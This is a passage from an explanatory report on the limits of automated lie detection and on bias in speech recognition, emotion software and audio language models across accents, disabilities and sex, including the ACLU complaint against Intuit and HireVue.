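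The other system, iBorderCtrl, analysed the face rather than the voice, although people often mention the two systems together. It was a European Union research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, with trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered an animated border guard's questions through a webcam, and software scored small movements of the face. The published test of the lie detector used about thirty volunteers, some playing liars, and found roughly 75 per cent accuracy on people whose data had not been used to train the software. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be below 60 per cent. The EU's research agency withheld many of the project's documents, and Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, sued for their release with only partial success.

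Trials at working borders cannot easily produce better accuracy figures, because researchers would have to know which travellers lied, and that is hard to establish reliably. The trials can show whether travellers understand the questions and whether the sensors work in a noisy hall. EU law now classes such lie-detection tools as high-risk.

### Ten liars among ten thousand travellers

A detector better than any of these might flag 80 per cent of liars (its sensitivity) and clear 80 per cent of honest people (its specificity). If an airport used it on 10,000 travellers, ten of whom were lying about something that matters, it would catch eight of the liars. It would also flag 20 per cent of the 9,990 honest travellers, or 1,998 people.

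The same detector looks much better in a police station where half the suspects are lying.

| | 10,000 travellers, 10 lying | 100 suspects, 50 lying |
|---|---|---|
| Liars flagged | 8 | 40 |
| Liars missed | 2 | 10 |
| Honest people flagged | 1,998 | 10 |
| Honest people cleared | 7,992 | 40 |
| Chance that a flagged person is lying | 0.4% | 80% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Only the base rate, the share of people who are lying, has changed. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and t the specificity, then

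chance that a flagged person is lying = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − t))

This effect is hard to see in laboratory studies, because 343 of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's analysis assessed equal numbers of lies and truths. When those judges called a statement a lie, they were right 56 per cent of the time. If people with the same hit and false alarm rates screened the 10,000 travellers, they would flag about five of the liars and 3,860 honest people, so about one accusation in 800 would be correct.

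The detector does better than random selection, since the 2,006 travellers it flags include eight liars, compared with an average of two among 2,006 chosen at random. That may justify using it if the follow-up is a glance at a passport. If the follow-up is a ten-minute interview, officers would spend 334 hours to find eight liars, and almost 2,000 innocent travellers would face suspicion.

An airport screening about 10,000 honest travellers and ten liars could raise the threshold to flag only the most suspicious voices. A detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 80 per cent has a d′ of about 1.68. At that d′, limiting false alarms to 1 per cent of honest travellers would reduce sensitivity to about 26 per cent. The detector would then flag 100 honest people and two or three liars, so more than 97 per cent of the people it flagged would still be honest. To catch eight liars and be right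 about half of the people it flagged, it would have to clear 99.92 per cent of honest travellers.

Running a second test on the people flagged by the first would help only if the two tests made different mistakes. Two independent tests would together flag six liars and 400 honest travellers, but someone whose voice shakes from fear of flying will probably fail both.

In the police station example, four out of five accusations are right, largely because the example assumes that half the suspects are lying. An officer who accused suspects at random would already be right half the time. If only one suspect in ten is lying, the chance that a flagged suspect is lying falls from 80 to 31 per cent. Nobody knows the real proportion, and an officer who overestimates it will trust the detector too much. Ten honest suspects in the table also fail the test, and a false result can be dangerous in an interrogation,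 as it was for Michael Crowe.

### Lying and intending harm

Border agencies care about lies mainly because they hope to find people who plan to smuggle drugs, overstay a visa or attack someone, but detecting a false statement is a different task. A traveller who says she is visiting her sister may be hiding a job interview or an affair. A courier who doesn't know that drugs are sewn into his suitcase will truthfully deny carrying anything illegal, and an attacker can answer every question about hotels and return flights truthfully. A perfect lie detector would flag the traveller and clear the courier and the attacker.

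Training a program to recognise harmful intent would require recordings of people before they acted, labelled with what they meant to do. Hardly any such recordings exist, because authorities learn the intentions of only a few travellers, mostly those they catch. Officers tend to catch people they already find suspicious, so a program trained on these cases would partly learn to pick out the people officers find suspicious. People who intended harm but changed their minds or were not caught would be labelled harmless.

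Researchers can ask volunteers to describe real or invented plans, but inventing a weekend trip is very different from hiding a planned crime. Skill at detecting one kind of lie may not transfer to another. Loconte and colleagues cite work in which models trained to recognise false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about intentions. They list malicious intentions among the subjects that still need study.

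Intent to cause serious harm is also much rarer than lying. If one traveller in ten million were planning an attack, a detector with 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity would flag about 100,000 innocent people for each attacker it found.

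## Accuracy across accents, languages and disabilities

Accuracy figures for lie detectors and for software that judges emotion or personality are averages over everyone tested, so a system can score well and still fail people with a particular accent, language or disability. Some failures start when software transcribes a person's words incorrectly. Others arise because speaking customs vary, because an illness or disability alters the voice, or because the people who label the training recordings look down on certain accents.

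### Whose words the software mishears

Any score calculated from a transcript depends on a speech recogniser. Researchers grade recognisers by word error rate, which compares the software's transcript with a careful human one:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words actually spoken

If a speech recogniser turns "I left that company in March" into "I left the company in much", it gets two of the six words wrong, a word error rate of 33 per cent. Added words also count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100 per cent.

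In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers on American speakers. The average word error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers, according to *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean. The gap came from how the software interpreted sounds, not how it predicted likely words. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) gives word error rates for four companies' recognisers on speech from the US Pacific Northwest.

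| Recogniser | White | Black | Chicanx (Mexican American) | Yakama (Indigenous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 23% | 21% |

The choice of speech recogniser mattered at least as much as the speaker's group. Amazon's recogniser made fewer errors for every group than the other three made for white speakers. An employer could reduce errors for every group by choosing a better recogniser, but Amazon's still made nearly twice as many errors for Chicanx speakers as for white speakers.

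Newer software has not reliably closed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings with a range of English accents. In each set they compared a standard accent (mainstream American or southern British) with the accent that had the most errors on average. The gap averaged 9 to 26 percentage points, depending on the set. It shrank significantly over the period in only two sets, and in one of those it widened again with the newest releases. The gap for most other accents would be smaller, because the researchers picked the accent with the most errors.

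New releases sometimes made recognition much worse for particular speakers. In 2023 Meta released MMS, a system built to cover more than a thousand languages. On simple English sentences read by people with the accent of Nkore, a Ugandan language, its error rate was 65 percentage points higher than that of an earlier recogniser, OpenAI's Whisper. Changes for the standard accents were considerably smaller. Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers run. Developers who never measure errors for an accent will not notice when a new version makes more of them, and only 12 of the 61 evaluations in developers' own reports took any account of accent diversity.

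Training speech recognition systems on recordings of neglected kinds of speech can greatly reduce their errors. Research summarised in *TRIDENT* found that Whisper had a word error rate of 89 per cent on Jamaican Patois. A smaller version of Whisper had an error rate of 30 per cent after further training on Patois, for which the researchers had collected about 43 hours of speech. By the formula they fitted to their results, doubling the amount of training speech cuts the error rate by about 17 per cent, slightly more than doubling the size of the model does.

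Dialects also cause speech recognition errors in languages other than English. In a 2026 contest on Chinese dialects, one of the top three systems in the restricted-training-data category got 11 per cent of characters wrong, according to the *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (2026). Most of its errors were wrong characters rather than missing ones, and these were concentrated in the difficult dialects.

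### Speech disorders and deafness

Error rates are higher still for some people with disabilities. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings of eight people whose dysarthria was caused by cerebral palsy or ALS, a progressive disease of the nerves that control muscles. The best services got 1 to 2 per cent of words wrong for the two people with mild dysarthria, but every service got more than 51 per cent wrong for the four with severe dysarthria.

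Four of the services were large language models that accept audio. They did no better than ordinary speech recognisers on severe dysarthria, although they might be expected to guess unclear words from context. GPT-4o tended to switch to other languages. Telling it to transcribe word for word reduced its error rate from 60.1 to 52.9 per cent. Stronger models have come out since, and the study had only eight speakers, so the averages could be quite different in another group.

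Speech recognisers have similar error rates for deaf speakers and people with severe dysarthria. A 2024 study by Robin Zhao and others found that recognisers got about half the words of deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers wrong, roughly ten times the usual rate. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, cites the study in its *Complaint of Discrimination* against Intuit and HireVue.

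Stammering causes a different kind of error. A person who stammers may repeat a sound or word, stretch a sound, or get stuck before one. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) illustrates how a recogniser can transcribe a sentence correctly when it is spoken fluently but wrongly when it is stammered. Voice systems also have to decide when a speaker has finished. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, note that software built around typical adult pauses can cut off a person who stops mid-sentence to think. An interview system that did this would score an incomplete answer, even if it transcribed the part it captured correctly.

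Transcripts can also contain clues to a speaker's health. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites a study in which the word error rate was 15 to 34 per cent for healthy older adults, depending on the task, and 23 to 34 per cent for those with memory complaints, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. It also cites work in which software detected dementia better from transcripts full of recognition errors than from correct ones, because the errors helped to identify the patients. A company that uses only transcripts to avoid judging people's voices may therefore still be judging them to some extent.

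### Whether transcript errors change the score

In the best direct test, bad transcripts did not produce bad scores. *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used mock video interviews with groups of 1,014 and 414 people. Humans and four speech recognisers transcribed the answers, and the researchers trained and tested scoring models on each kind of transcript. The commercial recognisers were biased in nearly every comparison, including those between people who spoke English as a second language and other interviewees, and between white interviewees and people of colour. The size of the bias varied between recognisers.

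This made no meaningful difference to the scores. The software agreed with human ratings about equally well in each group and did not noticeably change the gaps between the groups' average ratings.

A likely reason is that interview answers are long. If a recogniser gets 15 per cent of a 300-word answer wrong, 255 words are still correct, which is usually enough to show what the person was talking about. The models were also trained on transcripts with the same kinds of error. Neither reason is very reassuring for a deaf applicant whose transcript is half wrong, and the researchers compared results by ethnicity, first language and sex, but not by disability. They also used human ratings as the standard, so their test could not detect a bias that the raters and the software shared.

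### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

On 19 March 2025 the ACLU, its Colorado branch, the legal group Public Justice and the law firm Eisenberg & Baum filed a complaint about this risk. They sent it to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination. The complaint concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language.

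D.K. began seasonal work for the software company Intuit in late 2019, helping customers with their taxes. Intuit used software to measure how closely staff followed their scripts on the phone. According to the complaint, the software misrecognized D.K.'s speech and wrongly reported that she was departing from the script. Intuit could not correct her score, so it moved her from phone calls to written chat. Her other scores were high and she received a bonus every year. In 2021 Intuit promoted her to a job supporting about 400 colleagues, and in 2023 she warned the company that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants.

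In 2024, with her manager's encouragement, D.K. applied to become a seasonal manager at Intuit. The company asked her to complete a video interview on HireVue's platform, and she requested captions typed by a person so that she could follow the questions. Intuit told her that HireVue had optional subtitles. She says she couldn't find them and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which contained many mistakes.

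Intuit rejected D.K. in August. The next month she received an email advising her to give more concise answers, project confidence and "practice active listening". In *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace* (2025), she calls the last piece of advice deeply offensive.

The ACLU argues that HireVue's speech recogniser probably mistranscribed D.K.'s answers and so lowered her score. It makes a similar argument about her race, citing studies in which recognisers did worse with Indigenous speakers. HireVue and Intuit both told the trade publication HR Dive that the complaint was entirely without merit. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

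If Friedman is right, the argument about HireVue's scoring fails, no matter how badly speech recognisers handle deaf speech. The complaint contains no score or transcript from the interview. D.K. inferred from the email's return address and generic wording that HireVue's software had written the feedback, which is weaker evidence than either would be. The argument about captions does not depend on whether software or people judged her answers, because she could have been at a disadvantage in following the questions either way. Human judges would also have heard her accent and could have been influenced by it.

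No ruling or settlement had become public by early December 2026. The ACLU (2026) has also asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate another vendor, Criteria Corporation. The complaint mainly concerns a test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions, which the ACLU says closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism. The ACLU is also concerned that the company's AI video interviewing tools may work less well for disabled applicants and people with accents.

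### Vocal customs and tone languages

Software that uses the sound of the voice can misjudge speakers even with a perfect transcript, because the same sound can be a sign of different things in different languages. Pitch distinguishes words in Mandarin, where the syllable "ma" means "mother" with a high, level pitch and "scold" with a sharp fall. A program trained on English might mistake that fall for firmness or anger. English listeners might also hear a monotone as boredom, but Russian listeners would be less likely to, because a fairly flat pitch is common in Russian.

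Pauses and loudness also depend on custom. Some people wait a few seconds before answering a question to be polite, while others hear that silence as doubt. A family whose members talk over one another at dinner may sound quarrelsome to a quieter family.

People can nevertheless recognise many emotions in voices from other cultures. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021) combined 37 studies of speech and wordless sounds such as laughs, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised a wide range of positive and negative emotions from other cultures more often than chance, but did better with speakers from their own. The more the two cultures differed, the less accurate listeners were and the larger the advantage for their own culture.

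One explanation for the in-group advantage is that cultures express emotion in slightly different ways, much as regions have dialects. Another, described in *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage*, is that people try harder when they listen to their own group. The link with cultural distance fits the dialect theory well, because more distant cultures have had less chance to learn one another's habits. Motivation cannot affect software, but software does learn whichever dialect of emotion appears in its training data.

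In *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, two groups of listeners identified about 60 per cent of emotions, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and did well even in languages they did not know. The speech was acted, and listeners did better with more intense performances. *Speak or shout?* tested Chinese and Arab listeners on Mandarin, Arabic and English. The Chinese listeners were quicker and more accurate in Mandarin than in the other two languages, but the Arab listeners had no such advantage in Arabic.

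Judgments of honesty may be more uniform across languages, though this does not make them accurate. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* found that listeners with different native languages used the same pattern of vocal cues to judge a speaker's certainty and honesty, and that sharing the speaker's language gave them no advantage. But the listeners were all native speakers of Indo-European languages, a family that includes English, Spanish and Hindi. The researchers say the result needs testing in tone languages and in dialects where ordinary statements often end on a rise. A speaker of such a dialect could sound unsure, and therefore dishonest, to outsiders whatever their native language.

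Tests of emotion software in many languages do not always measure how well it transfers from one language to another. The VoxEmo researchers covered 15 languages but adapted their model to each dataset first, so their scores are little help in predicting how a model trained on English calls would judge calls in Thai. The steep fall in scores on new datasets in the same language is a better guide.

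### Conditions that change the voice

An illness or disability can alter the vocal cues that software uses to judge emotion or personality. *The order in speech disorder* (2025), a review of clinical research, covers attempts to detect Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease, multiple sclerosis, depression, schizophrenia, autism and other conditions from speech. Some of these detectors probably learned the background noise of the clinic, as the Alzheimer's classifiers did. But any of these conditions that does change the voice can also change a score meant to measure confidence or warmth.

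Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Design, construction and evaluation of emotional multimodal pathological speech database*, recorded Chinese speakers with and without dysarthria expressing emotions, and tested how well software could identify the emotions. Average accuracy was 78 per cent for people without the disorder and 60 per cent for people with it. When the software used only measurements of the vocal folds, accuracy was 51 and 38 per cent respectively.

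The researchers take the gap as a sign that the disease affects how patients express emotion. If so, better software could close only part of the gap, because some of the usual signs of emotion would be missing from the sound. A patient might feel cheerful but be unable to sound it, and software that labelled them "neutral" would be detecting the disease's effect on their muscles rather than their mood.

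Hickman's 2021 interview models gave higher extraversion scores to people who talked more, louder and faster, so disabilities that affect speech could distort the scores. Parkinson's disease often makes speech quiet and monotonous, which would lower the score however sociable the person was. Someone who stammers may say fewer words in a three-minute answer and so lose points. A hard-of-hearing person who talks loudly might gain points for extraversion, or seem angry to software that treats loudness as a sign of arousal. Some autistic people have a flatter or more sing-song intonation than listeners expect, and a model trained on those listeners' judgments could score them as bored or insincere.

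In lens model terms, these conditions make a cue less valid for some speakers, but the model judging the voice still uses it in the same way. Comparing speakers with recordings of their ordinary voice would remove part of the error for a stable condition. It would work less well for Parkinson's disease, which can vary with the time since the last dose of medicine, or for a stammer that gets worse in interviews.

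### Prejudice in the labels

Even a model that measures every voice correctly can learn to mark down an accent if the people who labelled its training data did so. Psychologists test for such prejudice with the matched-guise experiment. One person records the same passage in two accents, and listeners rate each recording, believing they are hearing two different people. Any difference in the ratings for intelligence or honesty must come from attitudes to the accent. A vendor could run this test on its own raters before training a model on their judgments.

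Lin, Tsai and colleagues trace the problem to a widespread belief that a dominant variety, such as General American English, is correct and that others, such as African American English, are faulty. They also cite research finding that test takers' first language affected their scores on automated English speaking tests. Some of this effect may reflect real differences in proficiency, since people whose first language is close to English have less to learn.

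Averaging over several raters does not remove a prejudice they share, as the ratings by Scherer's students showed. Using only the most common label can make the problem worse. *Cultural in-group advantage*, a study of 234 students, found that people were better at recognising emotion in faces and voices from their own group, which was sometimes defined by culture and less often by race. If one rater in five shares a speaker's background and hears enthusiasm where the other four hear anger, the majority label is "anger" and the best-informed vote is lost. Training on all the votes would preserve some of that rater's judgement.

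Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness*, recommend training raters to a common standard, using diverse panels and dropping raters who do poor work. They describe an earlier study of mock job interviews in which software often rated men well above women for professional and social skills. The researchers in that study suspected that the human raters had relied on gender stereotypes.

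Leaving group membership out of the data does not prevent this. Booth and colleagues did not give their own model the speakers' gender, but pitch and other vocal features carry that information. A model can likewise learn to penalise an accent without a label for it.

### What equal treatment means

Booth and colleagues also show why researchers have to check a model for group differences in more than one way. They recorded 511 college students in mock interviews, had at least three trained people rate each student, and trained a model on the students' words, voices and faces. For "hireability", the model's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.43 among women and 0.44 among men, so it was about equally accurate for both. The researchers then simulated an employer who picks the top 10 per cent. The employer would take the same share of men and women using the raters' scores, but 11 per cent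 of the women and 8 per cent of the men using the model's.

A common summary of such a difference is the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = lower selection rate ÷ higher selection rate

The ratio of selection rates here was about 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule used in US employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 counts as initial evidence of discrimination. But only about 50 people were selected, so the shortfall was roughly four men and could easily be due to chance.

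Software can also give two groups the same average score but be less accurate for one of them. Suppose that 100 applicants have a standard accent and 100 a minority one, and that half of each group would be above-average workers. Both groups get the same average score, and an employer shortlists the top half of each. If scores correlate with performance at 0.50 in the first group, about 33 of its 50 good workers make the list. If the correlation is zero in the second group, because its members use their voices differently, only about 25 of its 50 do, as would be expected from random selection. An audit that compared only average scores and selection rates would miss this difference.

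Researchers have therefore proposed measures that compare the kinds of mistake made in each group. Equalised odds requires that qualified people are equally likely to be selected whichever group they belong to, and that the same is true of unqualified people. Predictive parity, in a common version, requires that the people selected from each group are equally likely to be qualified. Software usually cannot satisfy both measures when the proportion of qualified people differs between groups. In this example, the software selects 80 per cent of qualified and 20 per cent of unqualified applicants in both groups.

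| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 32 |
| Unqualified and selected | 8 | 12 |
| All selected | 56 | 44 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 86% | 73% |

The software satisfies equalised odds exactly but fails predictive parity. Its adverse impact ratio is 44 ÷ 56, or 0.79, just under the four-fifths line. Raising group B's selection rate to match group A's would mean treating equally qualified people differently. Which measure matters most depends on the use and on why the groups differ. If the label "qualified" comes from prejudiced raters, the difference between group A's 60 and group B's 40 may not be real, and the measures that rely on that label cannot be trusted.

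Emotion recognition software needs the same checks, because its scores can differ between women and men. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites work in which it scored higher for women, but the direction varies. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) compared several methods of transferring emotion recognition from one collection of recordings to another. In one set of results, one method scored 10 to 13 points higher for women on happy, angry and sad speech, but 10 points higher for men on neutral speech. Another scored 14 to 17 points higher for men on neutral, happy and angry speech, but 20 points higher for women on sad speech. Averaging over the four emotions would hide much of the difference between women and men.

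Poor accuracy for a group is even harder to see in an overall error rate when the group is small. VoxPopuli, a collection of recordings that developers use to test recognisers, has about 1,800 hours of transcribed speech, of which only 29 hours are accented English, as Metzger and colleagues note. If a recogniser got 50 per cent of words wrong in those 29 hours and 5 per cent wrong in the rest, its overall error rate would be 5.7 per cent. Halving the errors for accented speakers would lower the overall rate only to 5.3 per cent.

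Reporting accuracy by group can still hide poor results if the groups are too broad. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites a study of four varieties spoken in the United States, including African American English and Spanglish, in which speech recognisers did worst for women who spoke minority dialects. Separate figures for women and for dialect speakers would understate the problem, because each would include people for whom the software worked better.

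Accuracy is also hard to measure for small groups. If software judged 25 of 50 deaf applicants correctly, its true accuracy for deaf applicants could plausibly be between about 36 and 64 per cent. Narrowing that range to ten percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 100 applicants. Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on a collection that has eight speakers with dysarthria.

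## What audio language models infer from a speaker's voice

Anyone can give an audio language model a recording, type "How much does this person earn?" and get an answer without building a dedicated detector. The model also receives the voice when nobody asks about it. For example, if a person asks aloud for career advice, their pitch or accent may change the advice.

### Asking a model about the speaker

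Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, asked 13 audio language models to describe speakers from 22,064 clips. Most clips came from videos of public lectures, and the researchers took details such as education and income from official biographies and public records. They used existing collections for weight, health and some ages. The prompt told each model to act as a "Forensic Vocal Profiler" and ignore the words. Another language model marked the answers, and refusals counted as wrong.

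The models were very good at identifying a speaker's sex, and the nine that the researchers class as open-source were right 92.9 per cent of the time on average. Most strikingly, one model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, scored 61.2 per cent for income and 58.3 per cent for education.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, asked eight models 2,345 questions about HearSay clips as part of a wider test of safety, fairness and privacy. They scored only the questions that a model answered, and reported the accuracy expected from guessing. The table compares the two tests, in percentages. The guessing rates for sex, accent and age assume the categories shown in HearSay's examples.

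| Attribute | Guessing | HearSay, average of nine open models | HearSay, best of 13 | VoxSafeBench, average of eight | VoxSafeBench, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 50 | 92.9 | 96.4 | – | – |
| Accent (seven groups) | 14 | 25.9 | 54.1 | – | – |
| Age (four bands) | 25 | 30.5 | 50.3 | – | – |
| Education | 25 | 14.5 | 58.3 | 29.7 | 45.3 |
| Income | 33 | 25.9 | 61.2 | 41.8 | 51.7 |
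| Social class | 33 | 26.6 | 47.2 | 21.9 | 50.5 |
| Weight | 25 | 25.0 | 43.8 | 31.8 | 42.3 |
| Health | 50 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 46.1 | 49.4 |

For the last five attributes, the average model did about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse. Gemini-3-Pro did best over all five in VoxSafeBench, with 39.8 per cent accuracy, compared with about 34 per cent for guessing.

The high scores come from choosing the best model separately for each attribute. With 13 models and eight attributes, some scores will be high by luck or because the answer a model gives most often happens to be common among the speakers. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the best model at inferring income, scored only 8 per cent for social class. Income and social class are correlated, so a model that could infer income from a voice should have done better.

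Kimi-Audio also scored very differently for social class in the two tests, with 29.9 per cent in HearSay and 50.5 per cent in VoxSafeBench. It refused at most 3 per cent of these questions in either test, so refusals can't explain the gap. VoxSafeBench used a smaller sample and a prompt that reminded the model that the voice might matter, and one or both may explain it.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested each model with an empty recording. For social attributes such as income, the weaker models gave much the same spread of answers with an empty recording as with a real one. MERaLiON was one of them, yet its 51.7 per cent for income was the second-highest score. If its answers did not depend on the voice, it can have scored that well only because the answer it gave most often was a common label. In that case, 33 per cent is too low a benchmark for income, and a score of 61 per cent is less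 impressive than it looks.

The recordings may also contain clues other than the voice. The words alone don't account for the results, because the models' accuracy fell below guessing when they had only transcripts. But the sound of a room can reveal a setting such as a lecture hall. One model correctly answered that a speaker had a doctorate, and its explanation cited the "formal, academic setting" among other things. The health clips have a different weakness, because they contain only coughs, laughs, sighs and throat-clearing, with no speech. None of the 13 models beat guessing on them.

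### Which attributes the voice carries

Sex is easy for a model to identify because men's and women's pitches differ so much. Age and accent also affect the sound of speech directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues asked models whether a voice belonged to a child, a middle-aged adult or an older one, and the best model was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for people. The stronger models correctly distinguished native from non-native accents 80 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with 98.5 per cent for people. Most of these voices were synthetic and the differences were deliberately obvious, so the models would probably do worse on ordinary calls.

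Income and education can be linked to accent, though neither is directly audible. In a country where wealthy people tend to share an accent, a model could do somewhat better than guessing by assuming that speakers with the accent are wealthy and others are not. But it would be wrong about every poor speaker with the accent and every rich speaker without it, so its inferences would be a bad basis for decisions about individuals.

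Neither test covered character, but an earlier study did. In *The Man Behind the Sound*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to infer 12 attributes from audio, including personality, social preferences, occupation and marital status. They first asked four models simple questions about existing recordings. The best model, Qwen2-Audio, was right 98.1 per cent of the time about sex, 68.0 per cent about age (17.3 by guessing) and 39.6 per cent about accent (4.9 by guessing). It also scored 90.5 per cent for "personality", but the researchers had no recordings labelled with personality and used acted emotions instead. The score therefore measures how well the model recognised emotions such as anger or joy performed by 24 actors, not the actors' personalities.

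The researchers then built a system that combines two models, which they call Gifts. It works in five steps.

1. A text model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads a transcript and a description of the sounds in a clip and writes advice on what to listen for.
2. An audio model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, listens to the clip and gives an answer, such as "middle class".
3. The text model writes questions that would support or undermine this answer, and the audio model replies "true", "false" or "uncertain" to each.
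4. The text model decides whether the answer is reasonable. If not, the audio model has to give a different one, and the text model picks the better of the two.
5. The text model combines the answers from all the clips of the same person.

On a test with 80 people, Gifts averaged 86.7 out of 100, compared with 76.9 for Gemini alone. Gifts scored 87.5 for income, 74.7 for personality and 95.7 for marital status. Near misses on income or personality earned partial credit, so these scores are not simply percentages of correct answers.

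The researchers invented the 80 people. Experts searched public sound libraries for clips that suggested each attribute, such as the sounds of a particular job, and the researchers randomly assigned the attributes and their clips to real speakers from another collection. The speakers' voices therefore contained no information about attributes assigned in this way, such as income or marital status. The system must have inferred these from the added sounds and words, and its high score shows that it makes the same associations as the experts. Claude, given only the transcripts and sound descriptions, scored 83.5 for income, slightly more than Gemini scored with the audio.

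Another test, which used 40 characters from American television dramas, has a similar problem. Casting directors choose actors who sound right for a part, so a model that has learned television's conventions can do well.

The privacy risk that worries the researchers is still real, because someone who secretly records a household captures the words and background noise as well as the voices. In a small comparison, 50 people listened to clips of three of the invented people and were allowed to replay them and use search engines. They averaged 67.3 out of 100 and took about 35 minutes, while Gifts scored 89.8 in about eight minutes.

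### Explanations that do not explain

Audio language models can give reasons for their answers, which may make a guess sound like an expert opinion. HearSay's appendix includes examples in which models correctly identified speakers' social class. In one explanation, a high pitch is a sign of little formal education and a lower class. In another, a relatively high pitch is a sign of more education and an upper-class background, so pitch supports neither conclusion.

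Asking a model for its reasoning can also change its answer. When Wang, Yang and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio for a speaker's accent, its answer was Scottish, which was correct. When they asked again and requested its reasoning, the answer changed to American, citing details of pronunciation. The model's accuracy on accents fell from 39.6 to 26.7 per cent when asked for reasoning.

The effect of asking for step-by-step reasoning depends on the model. In HearSay, it raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy by 22.1 points for accent and 10.8 for income, but lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy for income by 13.7 points. A persuasive explanation of why a candidate sounds unreliable therefore gives an employer no more reason to believe the model than a one-word answer would.

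### When nobody asks about the voice

A model can treat speakers differently without describing them. Researchers test for this by keeping the words the same and changing the speaker, as in the matched-guise experiments on human listeners.

In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave recordings of real people to 12 models and asked the models to write a story for the speaker, suggest hobbies, assess the speaker as a job candidate, cast them in a television show, or decide what a luxury shop should sell them. To compare the sexes, they used 91 actors who recorded the same 12 neutral sentences. To compare accents, they used 406 people with six different first languages who read the same paragraph in English.

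Another language model then picked out the details of each answer, such as the occupation of the person in the story. A human checker agreed with 97 per cent of a sample of these. For men and women, the bias score comes down to

score = 100 × ½ × (the sum, over all possible answers, of |share among women − share among men|)

Suppose a model suggests cooking to 50 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men, hiking to 20 and 40 per cent, and music to 30 per cent of each. The differences are 20, 20 and 0 points, so the score is 20. This means the model would have to change its suggestion for 20 per cent of the women to give both groups the same mix of suggestions.

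| Task | Average score by sex | Average score by accent |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| Writing a story | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Advising a luxury shop | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| Casting a television show | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Assessing a job candidate | 1.9 | 2.3 |

All 12 models suggested different hobbies to men and women, and the differences were larger than chance would explain. The most biased, DeSTA, scored 45.9. By the researchers' formula, about 54 per cent of the answers for the two groups overlap at that score, although the researchers say they barely overlap. DeSTA tended to suggest cooking and yoga to women and hiking and martial arts to men. In its stories, women were more often nurses and waitresses, and men were more often mechanics and jazz musicians.

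Some people might accept some of these differences, because if more women than men enjoy yoga, a model that suggests it more often to women may please more users on average. The researchers count any difference as bias because they consider the speaker's sex irrelevant to the request. That argument is strongest for the stories, which were about imaginary people, and for the job assessments.

The researchers warn against reading the low scores for job candidates as proof of fairness. Most models described nearly every candidate as moderately competent and worth average pay, which left little room for differences. Even so, five of the 12 models treated men and women differently by more than chance would explain. Most of the models were also small, and larger ones may react more to voices.

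Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, tested larger commercial models too. They matched recordings of men and women who said the same things and had similar ages and accents, 1,370 clips in all. Eight models had to choose which of two terms better described each speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", or "logical" or "emotional". The researchers measured stereotyping with a log odds ratio:

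log odds ratio = ln[(men given the male term × women given the female term) ÷ (men given the female term × women given the male term)]

The stereotyping score is 0 if the speaker's sex makes no difference. Gemini Pro 2.5 scored highest, at 0.63 for jobs and 0.34 for adjectives. If the model stereotyped men and women equally, it chose the stereotyped job about 58 per cent of the time and the stereotyped adjective about 54 per cent of the time, instead of 50. Three of the eight models showed no significant stereotyping.

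The gaps were wider when the model heard a man and a woman together and wrote a short profile of each. The odds of Gemini Pro using the word "analytical" were about 11 times higher for men, and the odds of "collaborative" were about five times higher for women. Hearing two people together probably leads the model to contrast them.

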